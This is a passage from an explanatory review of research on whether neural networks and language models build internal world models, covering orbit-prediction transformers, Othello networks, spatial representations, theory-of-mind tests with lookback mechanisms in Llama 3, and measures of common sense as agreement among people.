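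Let $\phi(x)$ be the square where the list $x$ ends, and $\hat{m}_D(x)$ the label that the network gives it after fine-tuning on the data $D$. Two scores compare pairs of lists:

$$R = P\big(\hat{m}_D(x) = \hat{m}_D(x') \mid \phi(x) = \phi(x')\big)$$

$$D\text{-score} = 1 - P\big(\hat{m}_D(x) = \hat{m}_D(x') \mid \phi(x) \neq \phi(x')\big)$$

The R-score is high if lists that end on the same square get the same label. The D-score is high if lists that end on different squares often get different labels. A network that gave every list the same label would have a perfect R-score but a very low D-score, so both scores must be high to show that a network is using the squares. Vafa and colleagues rescale the scores so that 1 is perfect and 0 is uninformative.

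### The laws that the orbit network implied

For the orbits, they simulated ten million solar systems and trained a transformer with 109 million parameters to predict a planet's next position. Its predictions on new systems had an $R^2$ above 0.9999. Its squared error one step ahead was about 6,000 times smaller than the error from assuming that the planet stays where it is.

The network did poorly in the fine-tuning tests. In the general version, it had to learn simple functions of a planet's position, velocity and mass. It often gave similar answers for orbits in very different states and different answers for orbits in similar ones. In a more concrete version, it was trained on the force at 1 per cent of the points along each planet's orbit in our solar system, and it predicted the force at the remaining points poorly.

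The researchers then tried to find out what law the network was following. They fine-tuned it on the strength of the force in about 9,000 simulated systems and applied *symbolic regression*, which searches for a short formula that fits a set of numbers. Newton's law is

$$F \propto \frac{m_1 m_2}{r^2},$$

where $m_1$ and $m_2$ are the two masses and $r$ is the distance between them. From five random samples of the network's predictions, the search returned five different formulas, including $F \propto \cos(\cos(2.19\,m_1))$. None resembled Newton's. As a check, the researchers made predictions with a simple method that knew the true masses and positions and used the two most similar examples. From those predictions, the same search recovered Newton's law all five times.

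All five formulas describe the same fine-tuned network, which computes a single function. If that function is irregular, a search limited to short formulas can easily return a different bad fit for each sample. The result shows that the network had not learned Newton's law, but it is weak evidence for Vafa and colleagues' conclusion that the network behaves as if it constructs a different law for each sample.

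The planet's mass might also be missing from the network altogether, because it has almost no effect on the planet's path round a much heavier sun. A heavier planet is pulled more strongly but needs proportionally more force to accelerate. A network trained only on paths therefore had hardly any way to learn the mass, but the tests count it as part of the state. A second experiment partly addresses this objection by using pairs of bodies with comparable masses, where both masses affect the motion. The results were about as bad, and this time the search returned a force that falls exponentially with distance.

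The researchers also tried three language models from 2025 (o3, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro). Each received whole orbits with the force filled in at ten points and no hint that these values were forces. Their predictions for the other points were mostly poor, although all three could surely have stated Newton's law if asked. The test was small, covering only five solar systems, but it illustrates how a system can be able to state a law and still fail to apply it to numbers.

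### Legal moves instead of boards

Vafa and colleagues also tested five network designs on the row of squares and on Othello. The table includes three of them. The LSTM and Mamba-2 process a sequence step by step and update a running state, whereas a transformer can refer back to the whole sequence.

| Network | Squares: R | Squares: D-score | Othello: R | Othello: D-score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
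| Transformer | 0.48 | 0.68 | 0.70 | 0.62 |
| Transformer, no pretraining | 0.27 | 0.74 | 0.71 | 0.84 |
| LSTM | 0.78 | 0.92 | 0.56 | 0.61 |
| Mamba-2 | 0.62 | 0.86 | 0.65 | 0.69 |

All the pretrained networks chose legal Othello moves at least 99 per cent of the time. Yet pretraining on 20 million games barely changed the transformer's $R$ on Othello and lowered its D-score.

Vafa and colleagues suggest that the networks group situations by which moves are legal. Two different Othello boards can allow exactly the same moves, and a network that only has to predict moves doesn't need to distinguish them. The transformer's D-score was 0.46 for pairs of different boards with the same legal moves and 0.63 for pairs with different legal moves. All five designs scored lower on pairs with the same legal moves in both domains. When the researchers fine-tuned a Mamba network to output the board, it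 often got some discs wrong but still produced a board with the right legal moves.

The explanation is plausible, but random labels are a harsh test of whether a network represents the board. A network that represents each square separately will represent two boards that differ by one disc almost identically, and with only 100 examples it will tend to give them the same label. A person who had to memorise arbitrary labels for boards would mix up similar ones too. Boards with the same legal moves are probably also more alike on average, which could explain part of the gap.

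Results were better on tasks that depend on the board in a regular way. The pretrained transformer correctly identified which colour had more discs 95.6 per cent of the time, against 75.4 per cent for the one without pretraining. Counting discs requires tracking which ones have changed colour, so the network had evidently learned a good deal about the board from pretraining.

### Was the force there before fine-tuning?

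Two replies to the orbit experiment, both from February 2026, disagree about what went wrong. Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026), in *From Kepler to Newton*, blame the form of the data. The original network received each coordinate as one of 7,000 tokens, and at the start of training the codes for neighbouring tokens were no more alike than the codes for distant ones. Even after training, a linear probe on these codes recovered the coordinates with an $R^2$ of only 0.86. They argue that a network can't compute a force that depends on distance unless it can measure distance. But this network predicted positions almost perfectly, so its later layers probably corrected much of the problem.

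In a second experiment, Liu and colleagues gave small transformers the exact coordinates of a single planet, with some noise added in training, and varied how many past positions each network could use. With 100 positions, linear probes recovered the size and shape of the ellipse with an $R^2$ of about 0.998, but the force with only about 0.9. With two positions, the probes recovered the force with an $R^2$ of about 0.999 and the ellipse with about 0.9. They call the first kind of network Keplerian and the second Newtonian.

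Newton's laws explain why two positions have this effect. Over a short time step $\Delta t$, the next position is approximately

$$\vec{r}_{t+1} \approx 2\vec{r}_t - \vec{r}_{t-1} + \Delta t^2\, \vec{a}_t,$$

where $\vec{a}_t$ is the acceleration that the sun's gravity causes. The first two terms continue the planet's motion in a straight line, and the last one bends it towards the sun. A network with only two positions can't fit an ellipse to a long history, so it has to work out the bend.

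The same equation makes the probe's success less impressive, because it can be rearranged to give the acceleration as a weighted sum of three positions. If a network has predicted the next position and still holds the last two, a linear probe can compute the direction and strength of the force from those three positions. A force computed this way comes almost directly from the network's output, so it is barely emergent in Li and colleagues' sense.

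The Keplerian networks also predicted better, because a long history makes them less sensitive to noise. Selecting networks purely for accuracy would therefore favor the ones that represent force less exactly. Liu and colleagues speculate that a Newtonian network would do better in situations unlike its training data. It is also not clear that a Keplerian network is less like a person, since few people think about force when they follow a planet across the sky, and people's untaught ideas about force are often wrong.

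The other reply is that the model already represented the force, but fine-tuning destroyed that representation. In *The Observer Effect in World Models*, Internò, Yamaguchi and colleagues (2026) repeated the orbit experiment with a transformer of the same size. They compared several ways of extracting the force on 50 sets of systems outside the range of the training data.

| Method | Correlation with the true force | Average error (%) |
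|---|---|---|
| Linear probe on the input | 0.45 | 65.2 |
| Linear probe on the unchanged network | 0.91 | 24.5 |
| Fine-tuning the last layer | 0.65 | 45.3 |
| Fine-tuning the whole network | 0.05 | 81.5 |

Full fine-tuning weakened the network's information about speed and distance but left its information about mass intact. Internò and colleagues attribute this to fine-tuning data in which every star had the same mass, which let the network rely on shortcuts. This explanation fits the test on our own solar system, which has only one star. It doesn't fit the search for a law, which failed even though Vafa and colleagues used stars whose masses varied up to tenfold.

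A correlation of 0.91 also doesn't show that the network contained Newton's law, because any quantity that falls steadily with distance will correlate with the force. The formula that Internò and colleagues obtained from their probe contains $1/r^2$ but adds an extra term that depends on the star's mass, whereas in Newton's law the mass multiplies $1/r^2$. The unchanged network seems to have contained a fair approximation to the force, which is more than the original study suggested, but not the law itself.

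Testing a network after fine-tuning can also overstate what it had learned before. Internò and colleagues tested networks that predicted a simulated supernova poorly after training. Linear probes recovered almost no information about the energy of the gas, with an average error of about 140 per cent. Full fine-tuning cut the error to 18 per cent, because the networks learned about energy from the new examples.

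A linear probe can succeed at recovering a quantity that the network didn't need to compute. In a simulation of turbulent gas, a formula fitted to the probe's output gave the energy as 1.48 times the pressure, very close to the true factor of 1.5. But pressure was one of the network's inputs, so the energy was already a linear function of the input data.

*Convergent World Representations and Divergent Tasks* (Park, 2026) offers a cleaner case, because the network clearly had the expected model. Park trained transformers on geometric questions about 5,075 real cities, such as the distance between two of them, and identified each city only by a number. A network trained on seven kinds of question arranged the cities internally as a recognisable map of the world. Park then invented 100 cities in the Atlantic and fine-tuned the network on one kind of question about them, mixed with some of its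 earlier training data. Fine-tuning on angles also enabled it to answer other kinds of question about the new cities, but after fine-tuning on distances it could answer only distance questions about them.

The same network, with the same map, passed or failed depending on the fine-tuning task. Adding new cities isn't quite the same as asking a new question about familiar orbits, but the result shows that failing after fine-tuning doesn't prove a network lacked a world model.

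Fine-tuning therefore measures what a network learns easily from particular examples. Vafa and colleagues meant to measure this, since they define a foundation model as something that learns, and it matters to anyone who wants to use a network on new problems. But fine-tuning is a poor guide to what the network represented beforehand. A linear probe on the unchanged network is a better guide, although it doesn't show whether the network uses the force to predict the orbit. An experimenter could test this by weakening the represented force and checking whether the predicted path straightens by the right amount.

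### Left, right, above and below

Language models might also learn a spatial model from text. *Linear Spatial World Models Emerge in Large Language Models* (Tehenan, Moya and colleagues, 2025) describes a search for one in a 3-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.2. The prompts were sentences such as "The cup is above the table", made from 61 objects and six relations. If the network represents space as people usually describe it, "above" and "below" should correspond to opposite directions in its internal state, and "above and to the right" should be the sum of "above" and "right".

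Linear probes identified the relation almost perfectly, but the relation is a word in the prompt, so a probe that only detected the word would do just as well. The angles between the directions representing each relation are more informative. In the full internal state, late in the network, "left" was within about 15 degrees of the exact opposite of "right". "Above" and "below" were 63 degrees away from being opposites. "In front" and "behind" were 84 degrees away, which made their directions almost unrelated.

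The relations matched ordinary space much more closely after Tehenan and colleagues reduced the state to the few dimensions in which the relations differed most. All three pairs were within about 12 degrees of being opposites, and the diagonal relations were on average 6 degrees from the sum of their parts, compared with 67 degrees in the full state. So part of the network's state is arranged much like ordinary space, but that part leaves out most of what distinguishes one phrase from another. A phrase such as "above and to the right" also contains the words for both simpler relations, so some of the agreement could come from mixing words rather than combining directions.

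The researchers also added these directions to the network's state and reported that its answers shifted accordingly. They counted an answer as a success if it contained the right word, so a direction that only made the word "above" more likely would pass. A better test would use a relation that the text doesn't state. If the cup is to the left of the book and the book is to the left of the lamp, a spatial model should place the cup to the left of the lamp, and moving the book in the network's state should change that conclusion only when the new arrangement requires it.

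### Dominoes and prime numbers

In *Beyond World Models*, Gupta and Pruthi (2026) argue that even if such tests proved that a network tracks every object in a scene and the rules by which the scene changes, this would still fall short of human understanding. One of their cases is a computer made of dominoes, which Douglas Hofstadter imagined in 2007. Each domino springs back up after it falls, so signals can run along chains of dominoes, split and loop. To test whether 641 is prime, someone places 641 dominoes in an input row and tips the first. The chains test possible divisors one after another, and a row called the divisor stretch falls if one of them divides 641. That row never falls, because 641 is prime.

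Their argument about this machine runs as follows:

1. As AI researchers usually use the term, a world model tracks objects, their states and the rules by which the states change. Here it would track which dominoes are standing and which have fallen.
2. Such a model can explain why a domino in the divisor stretch stayed up only by pointing to other dominoes. Its neighbour never fell, because the one before that never fell, and so on.
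3. A person who understands the machine has a better explanation, which is that 641 is prime. This accounts for the whole pattern at once.
4. No record of standing and falling dominoes, however complete, contains the concept of a prime number.
5. So a system can have a complete world model of the machine and lack what a person understands about it.

They do not claim that AI systems can't understand, only that a world model would not be enough to show that they do.

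Gupta and Pruthi consider the objection that a world model could include "641 is prime" among its states. They reply that the concept of a world model would then explain nothing. If researchers may add any abstraction they like, they can describe every case of understanding as a world model after the fact, and their choice of states provides all the explanation.

This complaint is fair against a theory that adds states whenever it fails, but much weaker against a researcher who names the abstract state in advance and tests for it. Force is also an abstraction that doesn't appear in a list of planetary positions, yet the orbit experiments could still have found it or failed to. A researcher could likewise look for a variable that separates prime inputs from others, change it, and check whether the network now predicts that the divisor stretch falls. Gupta and Pruthi accept that a model of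 a board game should track squares and ignore the grain of the wood, so they already allow states that summarise physical detail, and primality differs only in degree by summarising far more of it.

The reply does not show that a network with such a variable would understand the machine as a person does. The variable might be tied to one arrangement of dominoes, much as V-JEPA 2's behavior with hidden balls is narrow. Someone who knows why the divisor stretch stays up for 641 would expect the same result if the machine were arranged differently or used water and pipes, and could predict that the stretch would fall for 642.

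## How language models represent other people's beliefs

Unlike forces, board positions and prime numbers, a person's belief can be wrong about the world. To predict what someone will do, people often have to keep track of a claim they know is false. Psychologists call the ability to attribute beliefs, desires and intentions to others *theory of mind*, and they usually test it with false beliefs.

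In the best-known test of understanding other people's beliefs, which Simon Baron-Cohen, Alan Leslie and Uta Frith used in 1985, Sally puts a marble in a basket and leaves. While she is away, Anne moves it to a box. Children are then asked where Sally will look for the marble when she comes back. Most children from about four or five onwards say the basket, while younger ones usually say the box. Answering correctly seems to require keeping track of both where the marble is and where Sally thinks it is.

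A language model could pass a written version of this test by learning a pattern from its training data, without representing what Sally knows. Psychologists have published versions of the test for over 40 years, so the training data probably contain many stories in which someone leaves, someone else moves an object, and the right answer is the object's original location.

### The dispute over GPT-3.5 and GPT-4

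In early 2023, the psychologist Michal Kosinski reported that GPT-3.5 solved false-belief tasks about as well as nine-year-old children. In one of his stories, a bag of popcorn is labelled "chocolate", and Sam reads the label but can't see inside. GPT-3.5 gave "chocolate" a 99 per cent probability as the next word after "She believes that the bag is full of".

In *Large Language Models Fail on Trivial Alterations to Theory-of-Mind Tasks*, Ullman (2023) changed the story so that the label should no longer fool Sam. When he made the bag transparent, GPT-3.5 still gave "chocolate" a probability of 95 per cent. It gave 98 per cent when Sam could not read, and 87 per cent when she had filled the bag and written the label herself. Ullman compares this to a machine that gets a hundred small multiplications right but fails on 213 × 261. The failure counts for more than the average score, because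 a machine with a general method of multiplying would get them all right. He also argues that psychologists can trust these tests for children and still doubt a machine that passes them, since the machine may reach its answers in a different way.

Kosinski's final version, from 2024, used 40 new tasks written by an assistant who did not know the hypothesis. Each task came with matched stories in which the character's belief was true, and a model earned credit for the task only if it got all of them right. GPT-4 solved 75 per cent of the tasks, which *Understanding Large Language Models* (2026) describes as about the level of six-year-olds. *A Systematic Review on the Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2025) quotes Kosinski's reply that Ullman had altered only two of the 40 tasks.

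A model may fail an altered story because it lacks common sense about seeing, even if it has the concept of belief. Pi, Vadaparty and Bergen (2024), in *Dissecting the Ullman Variations with a SCALPEL*, changed the transparent-bag story a little at a time and concluded that models often failed because they did not infer that someone who sees a transparent container recognises what is in it.

*Testing theory of mind in large language models and humans* (Strachan, Albergo et al., 2024) compared models with 1,907 people on a wider set of tests. GPT-4 matched or beat people on false beliefs but did badly at detecting faux pas, in which someone says something awkward without realising it. Follow-up tests suggested that GPT-4 could make the inference but was reluctant to commit to it. LLaMA2 beat people on faux pas, but probably only because it was biased towards answering that characters don't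 know things. On *ToMBench* (2024), another broad set of tests, GPT-4 beat people on false beliefs but scored about 11 percentage points lower overall.

### Tests that are harder to recognise

In *Language Statistics and False Belief Reasoning*, Trott, Taylor and colleagues (2026) tested 41 open models, with up to about 32 billion parameters, on 192 Sally-Anne stories written for the study. Only 14 models gave reliably different probabilities depending on whether the character had been there when the object moved. The best models were right 74.5 per cent of the time, and people were right 82.7 per cent of the time.

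The same study found that both people and models were more likely to attribute a false belief when the passage ended with "John thinks the book is in the" than when it ended with "John looks for the book in the". The size of this bias in people was within the range found in the models, so the statistics of language could explain it. But people were more sensitive than any of the models to what the character knew, so what these models had learned from those statistics did not fully explain the human ability. The bias may also have affected Ullman's results. With the transparent bag, GPT-3.5 favoured chocolate after "She believes that the bag is full of", but popcorn after "She loves eating".

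Larger models do better, at least in games where a player has to act on a guess about someone else. In *Assessing mentalization in humans and large language models*, Sohail, Zhong and colleagues (2026) had models and people play an employee who chooses each round whether to work or shirk, while an employer chooses whether to inspect. The employer was an algorithm that adapted to the player's expectations. GPT-5 earned about as much as people did, as did GPT-4.1 when prompted to predict the employer's choice before making its own. In a version of rock-paper-scissors, GPT-5 adjusted to opponents of different sophistication and did better than people.

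A good score in such a game is not always evidence of a good model of the opponent. Asking Gemini 2.0 Flash to predict its opponent's choice before making its own raised its average score from 14.2 to 22.4, although its predictions were worse than guessing. Groups of players that changed their choice more often also tended to score higher, so some of the improvement could have come from being harder to predict.

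Google researchers designed a game that depends more directly on who knows what. In *Beyond Sally-Anne* (Rocca, Boukortt and colleagues, 2026), two copies of a model each receive a profession and have to pick the same word from a list of four without communicating. Suppose one is a baker, the other a florist, and the words are "bread", "rose", "wedding" and "house". If each knows the other's profession, "wedding" is the natural choice because it suits both. If only the baker knows the other's profession, both should pick "rose", because the florist has no reason to think of bread. If neither knows, "house" is the best choice because it isn't tied to either profession.

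Gemini 3.1 Pro made the expected choice almost every time in the first two cases. When one player knew more than the other, most of the other 13 models, many of them small, did so only 20 to 30 per cent of the time. When neither player knew, even Gemini struggled unless prompted to consider what its partner knew. In many failures, the model treated private knowledge as shared. However, Gemini 3.1 Pro had also written the scenarios, which may have made the intended words easier for it to find, and no people played the game for comparison. "House" is also a less obvious answer than the scoring requires, so some failures in the last case may reflect reasonable disagreement about which word stands out.

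### A lookup inside Llama 3

None of these tests shows how a model arrives at a right answer. In *Language Models Use Lookbacks to Track Beliefs*, Prakash, Shapira and colleagues (2025) examined the internal states of Llama-3-70B-Instruct, an 80-layer network, while it answered questions about very simple stories. In one story, Bob fills an opaque bottle with beer, and then Carla fills an opaque cup with coffee. The correct answer is "coffee" if the question is what Carla believes the cup contains, but "unknown" if it is what Bob believes, because he did not see Carla fill it.

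The network's solution relies on what the researchers call *ordering IDs*, which are labels for the order in which things appear. Bob is the first character, the bottle the first object and beer the first drink. Carla, the cup and coffee are second. For the question about Carla's cup, the steps are as follows:

1. In layers 20 to 34, the network's state at each name and container includes its label.
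2. By layers 33 to 38, the state at the word "coffee" includes copies of the labels "second character" and "second object", along with coffee's own label, "second drink". The state at "beer" includes the three matching labels for Bob's side of the story.
3. The question mentions Carla and the cup, so their labels are also copied to the last position in the text, the colon after "Answer". They match the pair at "coffee", and the network retrieves the label stored with that pair, "second drink".
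4. Between layers 52 and 56, the network uses this label to find the second drink and copies the word itself, "coffee", to the last position.

Prakash and colleagues call each retrieval a *lookback*. It is similar to finding a book with a catalogue number. One copy of the number is on the shelf beside the book (the address) and the other is on the reader's slip (the pointer). In the network, attention does the matching. The state at the last position gives a list of numbers $q$, the query, and the state at each earlier position $s$ gives another list, $k_s$, the key. The weight that the last position gives to position $s$ is

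$$\alpha_s \propto \exp\left(\frac{q \cdot k_s}{\sqrt{d}}\right),$$

where $d$ is the length of the lists. When the pointer in the query and the address in a key match, $q \cdot k_s$ is large, and most of the information comes from that position. For Bob and the cup, the pair is "first character" and "second object", which matches neither drink.

### An answer from neither run

The strongest evidence for this account comes from copying part of the network's state from one run into another. In the second run, Carla goes first and fills her cup with tea, and Bob then fills his bottle with another new drink. The question is still about Carla's cup, so the right answer is tea, which is now the first drink. The researchers copied the state at the final colon from this run into the original run, one layer at a time.

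If the swapped-in state contained the answer as a word, the original run would give "tea". If it contained only the label "first drink", the network would look up the first drink in the original story and answer "beer". The network answered "beer" for swaps between layers 34 and 52, and "tea" in all 80 cases for swaps after layer 56.

"Beer" is not the right answer to the original question and does not appear in the second story, but the researchers had predicted from their account that the swap would produce it. This result shows that the network uses the label, which a probe would not show.

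Because the stories contain only two drinks, a swap that merely disrupted "coffee" might leave "beer" as the obvious alternative. Two other results make this explanation less likely. Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct used the same kind of lookup in stories with three characters and three drinks, where disrupting the right answer would leave two wrong ones. In another test on Llama, the researchers swapped the labels at the names and containers. On their account, this alone should change nothing, because the address and the pointer both come from these labels and would still match. The answer changed reliably only when they also kept the states at the drinks fixed, so that the address stayed the same while the pointer changed.

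### When Bob can see Carla

In other stories, a sentence adds that Bob can observe Carla's actions but she cannot observe his, so Bob should now believe that the cup contains coffee. Prakash and colleagues found evidence of a third lookback, which uses a label for who can see whom.

Researchers took a story in which the character could not see the other's action and replaced some of the model's internal states with those from a story in which he could. In layers 10 to 23, replacing only the states at the sentence about seeing changed the model's answer from "unknown" to the drink. After layer 31, replacing only the states at the question and answer had the same effect. Between these ranges, the answer changed only when both sets of states were replaced together. A lookup would produce this pattern, because replacing either set alone would leave an address that no longer matched its pointer.

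It is less clear what this lookup retrieves. The researchers suspect that it retrieves Carla's label, which would let the network use her entry to answer a question about Bob. The swap became less effective when they blocked the sentence about seeing from drawing on the part of the story about the other character. This result fits their idea but does not establish it.

The evidence also covers a narrow range of cases. Each test used 80 samples that the model had answered correctly, so the tests show how the model succeeds but not how often. Llama-3-70B answered over 90 per cent of these questions correctly with or without sentences about seeing, but Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct answered only 31 per cent correctly when those sentences were included. Llama-3.1-405B and Qwen2.5-14B seem to use the same mechanism as Llama-3-70B. But when a story had three characters and some could see others, none of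 these three models could reliably work out what each character believed. All three models date from 2024, and nobody has shown that today's most capable models work the same way.

### Changing what a model infers

If models represent what other people think and want, changing those representations might make the models better at conversation. Wentao Zhu and colleagues showed in 2024 that linear probes could read different characters' beliefs from a model's internal state, and that intervening on these representations substantially changed the model's scores on theory-of-mind tests. In *CoSToM* (2026), Li, Shi and Deng tried to improve dialogue as well. They begin with an example in which a model correctly infers that its negotiating partner wants firewood but then offers water.

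In one study, researchers ran a dialogue through one copy of a model and transferred its state at a chosen layer to a second copy, which then had to answer questions about the speakers' beliefs, desires and intentions. With Llama-3-8B, the second copy identified one negotiator's desires about 41 per cent of the time when given the state from layer 2, but only 2 per cent of the time when given the state from layer 24. The researchers conclude that models represent mental states mostly in their early layers.

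A simpler explanation is that early layers still contain the words of the dialogue in a form the second copy can process. The score was already 37 per cent at layer 0, before the first copy could have inferred much about anyone's desires, so the second copy may have done most of the inference itself. Prakash and colleagues, whose swaps are better evidence of where the inference happens, found the main steps much deeper in a larger model.

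Li, Shi and Deng then trained small additions to the first copy's early layers so that the second copy would answer these questions correctly. Afterwards, they used the pair to write the next reply in a dialogue. Three graduate students rated the replies from 0 to 1. The table gives their ratings for Llama-3-8B in negotiations.

| Method | Reasoning about mental states | Coherence | Negotiating strategy |
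|---|---|---|---|
| No extra training | 0.165 | 0.430 | 0.460 |
| Trained to write out mental states first | 0.360 | 0.545 | 0.515 |
| Trained in all layers | 0.310 | 0.535 | 0.560 |
| CoSToM | 0.485 | 0.580 | 0.595 |

CoSToM's largest gain is on the least convincing measure. Raters are told to give the top mark only for explicit phrases such as "You believe that", and a reply with no psychological wording can score zero. A negotiator who silently works out that you need firewood and offers it would score badly. The strategy score is more relevant to behaviour, but CoSToM's lead on it over training in all layers is small. When GPT-5.1 did the rating, CoSToM was very slightly behind, at 0.571 against 0.576. With Qwen2.5-7B, its lead was larger under both kinds of judge.

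The training probably improved the replies, but this improvement is weak evidence that the model represented mental states better. The raters judged single replies, so the study does not show whether whole negotiations ended better. The researchers also did not test the effect of changing one inference. If they had changed the partner's inferred preference from firewood to water, and the model relied on that inference, it should have offered water and left the rest of its reply much the same.

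### Does a lookup count as a concept of belief?

There is a good case that the lookup represents characters' beliefs. It tracks which character has which information, whatever the names and drinks are, and it changes when one character can see another. The network's answers depend on it. This is more than a memorised response to Sally-Anne stories. The use of general-purpose labels is not a strong objection, because nobody knows how human brains store other people's beliefs, and brains might also use a general system to link people with facts.

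The first objection to it is that no character in the stories has a false belief, because each fills a different container and nobody changes the contents later. The model has to separate knowledge from ignorance, but it never has to keep a false belief apart from the truth, which is what the Sally-Anne test was designed to examine. The same lookup would also give the right answer if the question were what Carla *put* in the cup. The prompt also includes the rule that characters form beliefs only from what they do or observe, so the model did not have to supply it.

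Prakash and colleagues ran some tests on BigToM, a more varied set of stories that includes false beliefs, and found signs of similar lookups at similar depths. But the network stored the labels in largely different parts of its state for the two sets of stories, so someone who had learned to read the labels in one kind of story might misread them in another. The two sets could still share a concept, since different encodings can serve the same function.

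People can answer questions about others' beliefs, but they also use those beliefs to predict what others will do and feel. Someone who thinks Sally believes the marble is in the basket expects her to look there, to tell a friend it is there and to be surprised when it isn't. The lookup is good evidence that Llama 3 has an internal variable for who knows what in simple stories, which is an important part of the human concept, but it is not yet evidence of the whole concept. That would require a single change to the represented belief to alter the model's predictions of where Sally searches, what she tells the friend and whether she is surprised, while the model still placed the marble in the box.

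## Common sense as agreement among people

Common sense consists of beliefs that people expect almost everyone to have, such as that a dropped glass will probably break or that guests shouldn't search their host's drawers. AI researchers have often defined it by its content. *Episodic Reasoning for Vision-Based Human Action Recognition* quotes Douglas Lenat and colleagues, who described it as what an encyclopedia would assume its readers already knew, for example that an object can't be in two places at once. By this definition, a system has common sense if it knows enough of these obvious truths.

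Sociologists and anthropologists more often define a community's common sense as the beliefs its members hold and expect one another to hold. People rely on this expectation when they talk. Someone who tells a friend that the milk was out all night doesn't add that it may have gone off, because they expect the friend to know that milk spoils when it isn't kept cold.

The belief that a ball dropped by a walking person lands directly below the point of release is false, so it can't be common sense if common sense is a list of truths. If common sense is instead defined by agreement, the belief could qualify in a community where most people hold it and expect others to. *Toward a New Science of Common Sense* (2021) lists both the definition of common sense and the right tests for it among the open questions for AI.

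### Tests with an answer key

Most tests assume the first definition. Researchers write questions, decide which answers are right and report how often a model gives them. *Elements of World Knowledge (EWoK)* (Ivanova, 2025) describes a careful example with 4,374 items in 11 domains, from social interactions to spatial relations. Each item has two slightly different contexts and two slightly different target sentences. In an invented example, Ben is trying to lift a box, and Ana either takes the other end or sits on the box. The targets are "Ana is helping Ben" and "Ana is hindering Ben". A model should rate each target as more likely after the context it fits than after the other one. Because both targets appear with both contexts, preferring the more common sentence doesn't improve a model's score.

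The study tested 20 open models with 1.3 to 70 billion parameters, and all of them did worse than people. They did best on social interactions and social properties, and worst on physical and spatial relations. An answer key seems safe for items like these, because almost nobody would say that sitting on the box helps Ben. It is also appropriate for physics, where the right answer doesn't depend on whether people agree. *WorldBench* (2026), a newer test of physical understanding, includes questions with set answers. Models such as Gemini 2.5 Pro did only slightly better than chance on them.

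An answer key is less useful when it records one person's opinion. Nguyen, Watts and Whiting (2025), in *A large-scale evaluation of commonsense knowledge in humans and large language models*, cite audits of commonsense benchmarks in which new raters contradicted up to a quarter of the official answers. A benchmark writer's certainty doesn't prevent this problem. *Inter-Item Differences in Metacognitive Judgments* reports that when people choose between two answers, their confidence tracks how many others choose the same one, not whether it is right. The paper assumes that people with similar backgrounds rely on the same cues, so a writer who feels sure may only be choosing the answer that similar people would choose.

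### How much people agree

Mark Whiting and Duncan Watts measured this agreement in *A Framework for Quantifying Individual and Collective Common Sense* (2024). They collected 4,407 short statements from news reports, political campaign emails, books of aphorisms, two AI databases of everyday knowledge and online volunteers. In September 2022, 2,046 people recruited online each rated 50 of them, giving about 23 ratings per statement. Raters said whether they agreed with each statement and whether they thought most other people would.

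People agreed most on plainly worded facts about the physical world and much less on sayings. Only 12 of 21 raters accepted that "Eighty percent of success is showing up". Whiting told Knowledge at Wharton that each person's idea of common sense "may be uniquely their own".

Whiting and Watts also looked for groups of people who shared a large set of beliefs, and found that only small groups shared even a small fraction of the statements. Arithmetic partly explains this result. If 90 per cent of people accepted each of 50 statements, and their answers to different statements were unrelated, only about one person in 200 would accept all 50. People can therefore agree on nearly every statement taken separately and still hold slightly different sets of common-sense beliefs.

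The results also depend on which statements were chosen. The collection includes "A ball is round", but also a campaign email's claim that the politician Lizzie Fletcher will be an effective leader, which hardly anyone would call common sense. Raters classed 2,805 of the statements as opinions and only 1,602 as facts. The study is good evidence that people disagree about many claims that others present as obvious, but weaker evidence that they disagree about what is basic.

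### Language models as survey respondents

Nguyen and colleagues put the same two questions to 35 language models, in separate chats, and took whichever of "yes" and "no" the model was more likely to answer. The majority answer to a statement is the one that at least half of its human raters gave. A respondent's *consensus* score, $C$, is the share of statements on which their own opinion matches the majority's. Their *awareness* score, $A$, is the share on which they correctly predict the majority. The two are combined in a geometric mean, which the researchers call *commonsensicality*:

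$$M = \sqrt{C \times A}$$

A respondent who agrees with the majority on 80 per cent of statements and correctly predicts the majority's opinion on 85 per cent scores $\sqrt{0.80 \times 0.85} \approx 0.82$. This is a geometric mean, which is lower than an ordinary average when the two rates differ. Someone who agrees with the majority on half the statements but always predicts its opinion correctly would score 0.71, whereas an ordinary average would give 0.75.

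The median person scored 79.4 per cent, and 25 of the 35 models scored below that. The table shows some of the models.

| Model | Released | Consensus (%) | Awareness (%) | Commonsensicality (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mixtral-8x22B | April 2024 | 80.7 | 84.0 | 82.3 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | April 2024 | 78.0 | 83.3 | 80.6 |
| Flan-T5-XXL | October 2022 | 79.9 | 80.9 | 80.4 |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 71.9 | 79.6 | 75.7 |
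| Claude 3 Opus | March 2024 | 73.4 | 77.4 | 75.4 |
| Claude 3 Sonnet | March 2024 | 60.9 | 62.2 | 61.5 |
| Flan-T5-Small | October 2022 | 34.4 | 33.9 | 34.2 |

Mixtral-8x22B, the best model, ranked above 64.5 per cent of the people. Within a family of models, a tenfold increase in size was associated with a gain of about 8.6 points. But every model except GPT-5 dates from June 2024 or earlier, so the results do not describe current systems. Newer models would not necessarily score higher, since GPT-5 ranked below the much older and smaller Flan-T5-XXL.

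GPT-5 predicted what most people think far more often than it agreed with them. Awareness, the score for these predictions, may be more useful than the agreement score for judging whether a model has human concepts. A model that answers differently from most people may still represent their beliefs accurately, just as an anthropologist can understand a community's beliefs very well without sharing them.

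A low consensus score can also come from reading a sentence too literally. When the researchers let GPT-4o explain its answers to "People open a window when they feel hot", it sometimes rejected the statement because other people use fans or air conditioning. Those replies treated the sentence as a claim about everyone, while most readers would take it to describe what people usually do. GPT-4o clearly had the information about why people open windows, but understanding how such a sentence is meant is arguably part of common sense too.

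The scale has no obvious zero point either. Flan-T5-Small, with only 80 million parameters, scored about 34 per cent, much worse than a coin toss. The most likely explanation is that it answered "no" to nearly everything, while people agreed with about two-thirds of the statements. If so, a respondent who always said "yes" would score about 66 per cent without knowing anything, only about 13 points below the median person.

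Across 22 models, Nguyen and colleagues found no significant correlation between these agreement scores and accuracy on OpenBookQA, a multiple-choice test of elementary science and everyday facts, so a model's rank depends heavily on which definition of common sense a test uses. Claude 3 Sonnet scored 91.8 per cent on OpenBookQA, almost the same as people's 91.7, but was far below the typical person on agreement. A small model called OLMo-7B reached 72.7 per cent on agreement but scored 22.2 per cent on OpenBookQA, slightly worse than guessing, though it may have failed to answer in the required format.

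### A population made from one model

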